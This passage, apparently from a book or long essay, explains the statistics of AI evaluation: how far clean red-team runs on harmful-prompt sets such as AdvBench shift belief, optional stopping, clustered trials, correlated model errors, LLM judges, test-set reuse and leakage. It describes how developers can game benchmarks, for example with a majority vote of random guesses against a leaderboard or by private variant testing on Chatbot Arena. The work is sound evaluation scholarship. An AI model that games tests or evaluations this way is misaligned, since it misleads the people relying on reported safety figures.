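Companies that develop AI models test them with collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the absence of any harmful answer has the same weakness as NASA's 24 flights. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a result should move someone's opinion. She compares two claims about a model: either it gives harmful answers at a worrying rate p_u, or it does so at an acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n independent prompts is

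Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

One of her examples uses AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, with a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate half as high. If the model gives no harmful answers, the ratio is 0.77. A person who thought the two rates equally likely should then lower the probability of the worrying one from 50% to about 43%. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the model's rate at 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174, so the clean result cannot show that the model's rate is below the worrying one.

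The evidence is weak because the acceptable model also fails sometimes, and both models would usually get through 520 prompts. The table above shows only how often a bad model would pass. Kaur's ratio also takes into account how often a good model would pass, which roughly doubles the number of trials needed when the good model's failure rate is half the bad one's. To make the odds ten times more favourable at a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 4,602 clean prompts. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs 9,204. By the same formula, the hospital's 3,000 clean scans give a ratio of 0.86, which barely helps it choose between a model that misses one finding in 10,000 scans and one that misses one in 20,000.

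Kaur also calculates that if one of the 520 prompts had produced a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio would have been 1.54, raising the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to 61%. That is a larger change than the clean result produces, and the gap widens at lower rates. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result on 520 prompts changes the odds by about a quarter of a percent, while one failure almost doubles them.

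Suppose the acceptable failure rate is half the worrying rate. In n trials, a clean run and a run with one failure are then equally strong evidence when the worrying rate is about 0.69/n, or 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts. At higher rates, the clean run is stronger evidence. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the acceptable model by nearly 14 to 1. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, and she is right that a clean run of that size is useful evidence about common harms.

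But her statement that a clean result outweighs a single failure at such rates needs care, because both results may favour the model. If the worrying model fails 1 time in 100, it would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the acceptable model, by about 7 to 1. A single failure begins to count in the model's favour when the worrying rate reaches about 2.7 in 1,000. It is evidence against the model, but weaker than a clean result would have been in its favour, only when the worrying rate is between 1.33 and about 2.7 in 1,000.

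These figures are about how often a model gives harmful answers. A clean result is almost no evidence that the model can't give them at all, though one reproducible failure can come close to proving that it can. Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more data than testing a single model. According to Kaur, 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved that rate.

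Kaur's figures all depend on independent trials, and prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The assumption matters even more when an expert tries to break the model by adapting each attempt to the last answer, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends. One such trial can still be strong evidence. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of one to nine, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both provides no evidence either way, so readers need to know how often a company's experts break dangerous models and how often they break acceptable ones.

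### Stopping at a convenient moment

Testers can use the ordinary bounds if they fix the number of trials in advance. In practice, they often decide whether to continue by watching the results come in. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval may then fail, because its guarantee holds only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

Stopping early while the record has no failures does not make a tester's bound on the failure rate less reliable. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. She makes a false claim only if she reports a bound below that rate, which requires her first 2,995 trials to be free of failures. The chance of that is 5%, whatever her reason for stopping. If she stops sooner, the bound she reports is higher than the true rate and therefore correct. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probability,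 (1 − u)^t, for the chance that a language model has not yet given an answer in t attempts when it gives that answer with probability u. Its bound is higher because it covers every unseen answer at once, including ones that nobody has thought of. With 3,000 attempts and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 0.29% for each unseen answer instead of 0.1%.

A tester who responds to a failure by continuing until the figures look good again is more likely to pass a model that should fail. Suppose she wants to show a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. She plans to stop after 2,995 trials if there have been no failures, and otherwise to continue to about 4,740 trials and accept one failure, then about 6,290 and two, then about 7,750 and three. Under the ordinary bound, a model whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each check, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of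 the four. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks constantly and never gives up is certain to reach the wrong conclusion eventually.

Restarting the count after each failure is worse. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials will produce a run of 2,995 successes after about 19,000 trials on average, so developers who keep testing will eventually have one to report. Restarting is legitimate when the developers have changed the model, because the new version needs its own record. But if their changes make no difference, each new count has another 5% chance of reaching 2,995 without a failure. The hospital should find out whether the developers checked any scans before the 3,000, and what happened in those earlier counts.

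Statisticians repair the problem with anytime-valid bounds, which keep their error below 5% at all sample sizes together, so that a tester can look whenever she likes and stop for any reason. A series of such bounds is called a confidence sequence. The simplest way to construct one is to divide the 5% among all the possible stopping points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives the nth trial a share proportional to 1/n², because those shares add up to a finite total even if testing never ends. Its margin of error is

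√(ln(2/δ_n) ÷ 2n), where δ_n = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²).

For 3,000 trials without a failure, this formula gives an upper bound of 5.8%, against 0.1% from the rule of three. The bound is looser mainly because the formula works for any average of numbers between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Even the version for a fixed number of trials, which makes no allowance for choosing when to stop, gives 2.5%.

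A method designed for rare failures loses much less. Suppose the tester starts with one coin and bets on every trial that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If she sizes her bets for a true rate of 1 in 10,000, each success multiplies her money by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. The bets are fair if the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and unfavourable if it is higher, so in either case her chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most one in 20. She can therefore stop as soon as she has 20 coins and claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

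She needs about 3,330 trials if there are no failures, about 5,900 if there is one and about 8,400 if there are two. A tester who fixed the number of allowed failures in advance would need 2,995 trials for none, about 4,740 for one and about 6,290 for two. Being free to look at any time therefore requires between a tenth and a third more trials here, and the scan model's 3,000 would be slightly too few. The number also depends on the bet. If the tester had prepared for a true rate of 1 in 2,000 instead, she would need almost 6,000 clean trials, but a single failure would only halve her money.

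When engineers can reason about a program's code, they can avoid many of these trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor with a fault that can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the inputs it receives in use. The paper's software first proves that all smaller inputs are safe, then runs the monitor only on the rest, where each trial is 176 times as informative as an ordinary one. On such programs it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, and its intervals are valid no matter when it stops. Nobody can yet do this for a network whose readings no one can explain, so the hospital has to rely on ordinary sampling.

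### Audits that choose their own cases

Zhou and colleagues extend the betting method to testers who also choose which cases to examine as they go. Such testers often look at only 10 to 50 cases and concentrate on those where they suspect a weakness, so their results cannot be used to estimate the model's average failure rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask whether there is any group, making up at least 5% of all cases, on which the model scores below a chosen threshold. The tester bets against whichever group looks weakest, and if she wins 20 times her stake, she can conclude that such a group exists.

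They tried this on a program that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. With a threshold of 83%, an automated tester that learned from each result soon concentrated on the weak categories without being given them in advance. The tester needed fewer notes to show that the program had a weakness than methods with sampling plans fixed in advance. In a separate simulation with an artificial weakness in chemistry questions, a tester given the location of the weakness could find it in 15 to 25 questions.

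Passing such an audit is much harder to interpret than failing it. The tester might have been bad at finding weaknesses, and in the simulations the testers with fixed plans often passed models that had one. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing would rule out any weak group if the tester were certain to find one eventually and could test unlimited cases, which no hospital's tester can. They also prove that there is no sound way to pass a model early, because until the tester has used the planned number of cases, any method that wrongly passes weak models at most 5% of the time will also pass good ones at most 5% of the time. The hospital could use such an audit to find out quickly whether its model does badly on, say, patients with pacemakers, if they make up at least 5% of its patients. It would still need the long, randomly chosen series of scans to show that the model misses no more than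 one finding in 10,000.

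## When trials are not independent

The hospital's bound of one missed finding in 1,000 scans assumes 3,000 independent trials, but the scans come from only 300 patients. The bound should be higher, by an amount that depends on how strongly the outcomes of each patient's ten scans are correlated.

In the worst case, a patient's ten scans always succeed or fail together. The record then amounts to 300 trials, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1%, ten times the earlier figure. The hospital can rely on this bound however similar a patient's scans are, as long as the patients are independent. With no failures among 300 patients, it can be 95% confident that the model misses something in at most 1% of patients, and the share of scans with a miss cannot exceed the share of patients with one.

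### The design effect

Survey researchers met this problem early, because interviewing ten people in one neighbourhood is cheaper than interviewing one person in each of ten, but tells them less. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish described the loss by a number called the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to programs that classify texts when each person has written several. If all groups are the same size,

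design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster. A cluster is a group of trials that tend to succeed or fail together because they share something. The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match.

The formula comes from the variance of the average outcome. If n trials each have failure rate p, each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n. In a record made of clusters of m trials, each outcome also has a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would estimate p equally precisely.

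One can also read ρ as the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. Anglin simulated a program that was right about 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people. The variance between people was therefore 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 90% success rate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so ρ was 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11.

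For the scan model, m is 10. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, the effective sample size is 3,000/3.7 ≈ 811, and the approximate bound is 3/811, or 0.37%. Scanning each of the 300 patients ten more times would raise the effective sample size only to 896, while scanning 300 new patients ten times each would raise it to 1,622. Even with unlimited scans per patient, the effective sample size for 300 patients could never exceed 300/ρ, or 1,000.

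Anglin gives a similar comparison for a researcher who can label 400 texts by hand, assuming a program that is right 90% of the time and a ρ of 0.1. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points if each person contributes 10 texts and 9.3 points if each contributes 50.

### What clustering does to real tests

Repeated answers to one question form the most obvious clusters. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people by name, gave each of 120 prompts to four models five times. The ρ among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

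Different questions can be almost as repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on maintaining industrial equipment, with many questions built from each underlying rule. Models nearly always got all the questions from a rule right or all of them wrong (ρ of about 0.9), so the effective sample size was around 130, a fortieth of the number of questions. For a model that answers 75% correctly, the margin of error rose from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could not separate three leading models that scored within a point of each other.

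Even a tiny ρ can matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge whose 14 subjects contain about 859 questions each. It calculated ρ for the difference in scores between models adjacent in the ranking. The median ρ was 0.001, which gave a design effect of 1.88 at that cluster size. For one pair the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between the two models came mainly from a few subjects.

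People who report test results often leave out what readers need for this calculation. Kaur discusses a document in which the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as a trial, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The failure rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter, might be quite different, and readers can't calculate it because the document does not give the number of harmful responses.

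### Why a clean record needs more care

A clean record can't be used to estimate the ρ in the design effect, because its outcomes do not vary. The scan model's observed failure rate is zero for every patient, so the variance between patients and the total variance are both zero, and ρ is zero divided by zero. The hospital has to estimate ρ from other data, such as the model's harmless errors on the same scans or the serious failures of an earlier version. Neither is a perfect substitute. Missed rib fractures, for example, may cluster by patient less than missed tumours do.

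The choice of ρ changes the bound considerably, from approximately 0.19% at ρ = 0.1 to 0.64% at ρ = 0.6. A hospital with no good reason to prefer one value could report the 1% bound, which holds for every ρ, or assign a probability to each value, as a Bayesian would.

Even if the hospital knew ρ, the formula would be only a guide, because the chance of a clean record also depends on how the failures are spread among patients. If ρ is 0.3 because the model fails on about 30% of the scans of certain unusual patients and never on anyone else's, the exact bound is 0.31%. If the model fails on every scan of a very few patients and at a uniform low rate on everyone else's, ρ can also be 0.3, but the bound is 0.14%. The second bound is lower because most of the failures are scattered among many patients, so a series of 300 patients would probably include at least one.

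Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same ρ, it gives the scan model a bound of 0.23%. All three figures are above the 0.1% for independent scans, because clustering always makes a clean record more likely at a given failure rate. They are also below the 0.37% from the effective sample size, so the simple formula is conservative here.

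### Clustered standard errors

When a record contains some failures, an evaluator can measure the effect of clustering directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to language-model testing a method that social scientists already used, the clustered standard error. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from one sample to another. Miller's formula is equivalent to

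SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

where s_ic is the score on trial i in cluster c and s̄ is the average score. To use it, subtract the average from each score, add up the remainders within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of trials. If the outcomes in a cluster are unrelated, their remainders largely cancel. If they go up and down together, the cluster's total is large.

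Suppose the scan model had missed 30 findings in its 3,000 scans. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.18 percentage points regardless of which patients the misses came from. The clustered formula gives 0.17 points if they came from 30 different patients, and 0.57 points if they were all ten scans of three patients. It doesn't help with the hospital's actual record, which has no misses. Every remainder is then zero, so the standard error is also zero, which would mean that the hospital knew the failure rate exactly.

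Miller measured the inflation on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. The number of trials needed rises with the square of this ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 700. MGSM has the same structure as the scans, with ten trials in each cluster, and its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. This makes the 0.3 in the scan example believable, although translated mathematics problems are weak evidence about chest scans.

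Sampling several answers to each question reduces the standard error, up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers to each question instead of one reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. Unlimited answers would reduce it by two-thirds, the same as tripling the number of questions. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question first and then treating the question as the trial. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that treating every answer as a separate trial is an error the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called pseudoreplication.

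*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models that answer the same questions. It uses a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each cluster, and each question within it, to be easier or harder than average. In three simulations with 250 clusters, the clustered standard error was on average about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one, and it grew with cluster size and the strength of the correlation. Mandujano Reyes also warns that when clustering is weak, the fitting software may estimate it as exactly zero and return results as if the trials were independent. An evaluator can guard against this by also computing Miller's formula.

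Clustering is less of a problem in comparisons. If the model and the hospital's doctors read the same scans, a patient who is hard for both lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference between them. Only patients on whom one does much better than the other widen the margin of error for that difference.

### Having too few clusters

A clustered standard error is estimated from the differences between clusters, so with only a handful of clusters it is imprecise and usually too low. Didenko and colleagues cite work by the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time.

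Ignoring clusters altogether is much worse. In Anglin's simulations with 5 to 50 people and about 30 texts from each, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true success rate only about 65% of the time. To correct for clustering, she first replaces the number of texts with the effective sample size. She then multiplies that by (1.96/t)², where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval and t is the larger multiplier for small samples, based on the number of clusters minus one. The second step changes almost nothing with 300 clusters, but halves the effective sample size with five. With 20 simulated people, one type of interval contained the true rate 93.0% of the time after the first step and 94.7% after both.

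She recommends using the corrected sample size in a Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval. These intervals stay accurate when the success rate is close to 100% because they add a few imaginary successes and failures to the data. The textbook interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, often fails there even without clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, gives similar advice for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

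Another approach is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws clusters at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time to see how much it changes. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that does this, keeping together answers to the same question or questions about the same passage. But if a record has no failures, every sample drawn from it will have none either, and the bootstrap will put the failure rate at exactly zero. Anglin's version prevents this by adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure. She prefers this version when each person has written only about three texts, and the two-step correction when they have written more.

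None of these corrections can make up for having too few clusters. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually test more patients, passages or templates, with fewer examples of each.

### Finding the clusters

These methods work only if the evaluator has grouped the trials correctly, and a list of results rarely shows which trials belong together. A practical way to find out is to take two trials at a time and ask what could make both fail. In a benchmark, the cause might be a shared passage, template, author or source document, or one question might be a translation or paraphrase of the other. For the scans, it might be a shared patient, machine or technician.

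The evaluator then counts the groups that each possible cause creates and repeats the calculation with the largest groups that could plausibly matter. For example, if a developer writes 520 harmful prompts from 21 templates, with about 25 prompts to a template, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4 and an effective sample size of 153. If the model never fails on these prompts, the approximate upper bound on its failure rate is 2%, compared with 0.57% for independent prompts.

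Trials that share a feature don't always need to be treated as a cluster. Didenko and colleagues cite work by the economist Alberto Abadie and others, who argue that the decision depends on how people drew the sample, and not just on whether outcomes are correlated. Anglin asks whether users will apply the program beyond the people whose texts were in the test. If the hospital's scans came from its only two machines and it will keep using both, it doesn't need to generalize to other machines and can simply report a failure rate for each. If it intends to buy a third, it has only two machines from which to estimate how the model will do on the new one. Anyone who wants to use the model in a sixth hospital faces the same problem with the results from the first five.

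### Programs that fail on the same inputs

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, is meant to make up for unreliable programs. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on about one input in 330,000.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), where they describe it as fundamental to the claims made for multi-version programming. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran each version on a million tests. The versions were individually very reliable (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*),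 but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the particular problem they had set. Advocates of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two later accused some of them of describing the work inaccurately.

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and p the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ², and the average of θ² is p² plus the variance of θ. Their failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each program fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but all the failures fall within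 the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time. Two programs then fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times more often than independence predicts. A majority vote among three programs fails on about one input in 3,600, which is better than a single program but much worse than the one in 330,000 that independence predicts.

When programs are very reliable, it may be impossible to test whether they fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such programs and that the informal arguments for it are too weak. Independence has become a practical question again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*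 (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions of a program from one specification.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and more answer options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

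Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on errors more often. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A hospital that chooses two highly accurate models from rival suppliers may therefore find that their errors are less independent than it expected.

These figures measure how often models that are both wrong give the same answer, not how often they are wrong together. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. For a vote the distinction matters little, because a shared wrong answer can win the majority whether it comes from a tempting option or a shared flaw. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer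 87% of the time. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. With independent errors, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have produced a correct majority on about 95% of questions. On 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, but a user has no way of knowing which one.

### What a second model adds

When a second model agrees with the first that a scan is clear, the strength of that evidence depends on how many errors the two share. Suppose each model misses one dangerous finding in 20. If their errors are independent, they both miss one in 400, so adding the second model cuts the risk by a factor of 20. If the second misses half of the findings that the first misses, they both miss one in 40, and adding it only halves the risk. Agreement also doesn't increase the number of patients, so a track record of two models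 agreeing on 3,000 scans of 300 people still covers only 300 people.

The danger is greater when one model scores another's answers, because a mistake that both make is recorded as a success. Kim and colleagues used the leaderboard data to simulate this, treating one model's answers as correct. The judging models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, in some cases especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

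If a judge detects a fixed fraction d of all failures, the chance that it finds none in n independent trials with failure rate p is (1 − pd)^n, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/(nd). If a judging model that detects 40% of failures found none in 3,000 independent scans, the bound would be 0.25%, compared with 0.1% for a judge that detects every failure. If it always made the same mistakes as the model being tested, it would detect no failures, and a clean record would put no bound on the failure rate.

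Measuring d requires real failures that people have confirmed, and Kim and colleagues advise checking each model-judge pair against correct answers. The hospital's model has no known failures, so its doctors would have to show the judge scans that earlier versions got wrong. That may make the judge look better than it is if the new model's remaining failures are harder to spot.

Disagreement is more useful, because when two models differ over whether a scan shows something dangerous, one of them must be wrong. The doctors can check those scans first, which finds failures much faster than checking scans at random but misses any that both models share. To estimate how many they missed, the doctors also need to check a random sample of the scans on which the models agree.

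## Checking that the test results are genuine

The bounds calculated so far assume that every recorded success is genuine. But the developers may have chosen this version of the scan model because it did better than many others on these same scans. The model may also have been trained on some of the scans, or it may succeed through a shortcut that works only in the test. Any of these faults can make a record of 30,000 trials as misleading as one of 3,000, so the hospital needs to know how the record was produced as well as how long it is.

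### Picking the best of many models

Suppose the developers trained 20 versions, each of which misses one finding in 1,000 scans, and tested them all on the same 3,000 scans. If the scans are independent, each version has a 5% chance of missing nothing. If the versions also miss unrelated scans, the chance that at least one of them misses nothing is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The developers would naturally release that one, although it is no better than the other 19. Choosing or adjusting models by their scores on the same test items later cited as evidence is called test-set reuse.

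The hospital can allow for this by dividing its 5% chance of error among the 20 versions. The upper bound is then the rate p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05/20, or about 6/n. For 3,000 scans that is 0.2%, twice the figure for a single version. With 1,000 versions it would be 0.33%. The correction is valid whether or not the versions make the same mistakes. It would be stricter than necessary if they all missed the same scans, because 20 versions would then be no more likely than one to produce a clean record.

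Records with failures need a similar correction. The chance that one model's score on n independent items differs from its true success rate by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to any of k models is at most k times as large. Setting that to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2k/0.05) ÷ 2n).

On a test of 10,000 items, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of models appears inside a logarithm.

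### Letting each score guide the next model

The formula above holds only if the developers fix their list of models before they see any scores, but they usually look at how one version did before building the next. After k scores, the latest model could be any of many models, one for each sequence of scores they might have seen. The number of possible models grows exponentially with k, so its logarithm grows in proportion to k, and the worst-case error grows roughly as √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

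Repeated submissions can raise a test score without any real skill. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and anyone who submits a set of answers gets back its score. A developer submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point, and the best will be about 51.6%. The developer then reverses every set that scored below 50%, which raises the average to 50.4%, and answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sets. The vote combines their small advantages and scores about 60% on the test, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

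| Models tested on 10,000 items | Error grows with | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| One | √(1/n) | 1.4 points |
| 1,000, all fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 2.3 points |
| 1,000, each able to depend on earlier scores | √(k/n) at worst | 10 points by the trick above, where √(k/n) is 32 points |

The trick's gain is about √(k/n)/π when k, the number of sets of guesses, is well below n, the number of questions. With 10,000 of each, the vote would score about 79%.

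A larger test set reduces the harm from reusing it, but developers can undo the improvement by testing more models. They can do even more damage if they see which items a model failed. If a model misses three of 3,000 scans and they train it on those three until it gets them right, it will have a clean record but may do no better on the next 3,000.

### Test sets that limit what they reveal

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposes a test set that people can safely reuse. A program called Thresholdout controls developers' access to a holdout, a set of items kept out of training. When the developers ask for a model's score, the program compares the model's scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout items. If they differ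 by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the model has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the training data. The program then returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy scores, it stops answering.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any answer can depend on one person's data, or here on one test item. With a budget of B, noise of size σ and n holdout items, Thresholdout keeps the privacy parameter to 2B/(σn). For 10,000 items, noise of about one percentage point and a budget of five, this is 0.1. Replacing any one item would then change the probability of any series of answers by at most about 11%, so developers can't learn much about particular items. Only models that overfit use up the budget. With a somewhat weaker definition of privacy, the number of overfitted models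 the method can handle grows with the square of the number of items, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018).

A competition has to publish scores, so it needs a different method. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, aimed only to keep an accurate score for each team's best submission. The Ladder reports a new score when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The 1,000 sets of random guesses would fail against this method because nearly all of them would get the same reply, so the developer would not know which to reverse. If the margin is one point, a team that starts at 50% can see at most 50 improvements, however often it submits. Blum and Hardt proved that the published score stays accurate even when teams adapt their submissions to earlier scores, and tried the method on real submissions to a contest on the competition website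 Kaggle.

A team can weaken this safeguard by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed to keep the error within ε is roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts therefore need about ten times as many items as one, and halving the error takes about eight times as many.

### What reuse has done in practice

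Most researchers use neither method, yet the damage has often been small. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They took new images from the same sources, labelled them according to the original instructions, and tested old and new models on them. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of about one point.

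The later, more accurate models lost less accuracy on the new images than the earlier ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model that scored 90% on the old images would get about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 95% would get about 88%. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop in accuracy, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most scores to learn from.

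Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. They had asked crowd workers which photographs showed a given object. Average ImageNet accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set for the images workers selected most often, but 12 points lower for images selected about as often as the originals. Selection rates do not fully explain this drop, because the images in the harder set had been selected slightly more often than the originals. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that noise had made the measured rates misleading, and that correcting for it left a drop of under four points. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which their method would not detect.

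In 2019, Roelofs and another group of colleagues found much the same in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Teams could check their progress repeatedly against one set of items, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. When the researchers compared the two sets of scores, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Recht and colleagues suggest two explanations for why theory predicts worse overfitting than they found. Researchers may unintentionally behave like the Ladder by paying attention only to results that clearly beat the previous best. Or they may be choosing from a narrow range of models, all trained in similar ways on the same data, so that no one could have built anything like the vote of random guesses. On CIFAR-10 the models made many of the same mistakes, which somewhat supports the second explanation, but the experiments could not show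 which explanation was right.

Test results can be misleading when participants can hide most of their attempts. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many variants privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would on average have been about two standard errors too high. New votes can correct for that luck, but not for training a model to suit these particular voters. The same paper found that even limited extra data from the Arena could improve a model's results by up to 112% on a test drawn from the same kind of conversation, which it describes as overfitting to the Arena rather than general quality.

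### Test items that reach the training data

A model can also do well because it has already seen the answers. Leakage is any route by which information about test items reaches a model that should not have it. Contamination is leakage in which the items or their answers were available in training. Leakage can be accidental. Suppose developers have ten scans of every patient, put a random four-fifths of all the scans into training and test the model on the rest. For a given test scan, the chance that none of the same patient's nine other scans went into training is about one in two million. The model could recognise almost every patient, so the test results would not show how well it reads scans from new patients.

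A 2023 survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that researchers had reported leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, complicated models had appeared to do much better than simple statistical ones, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

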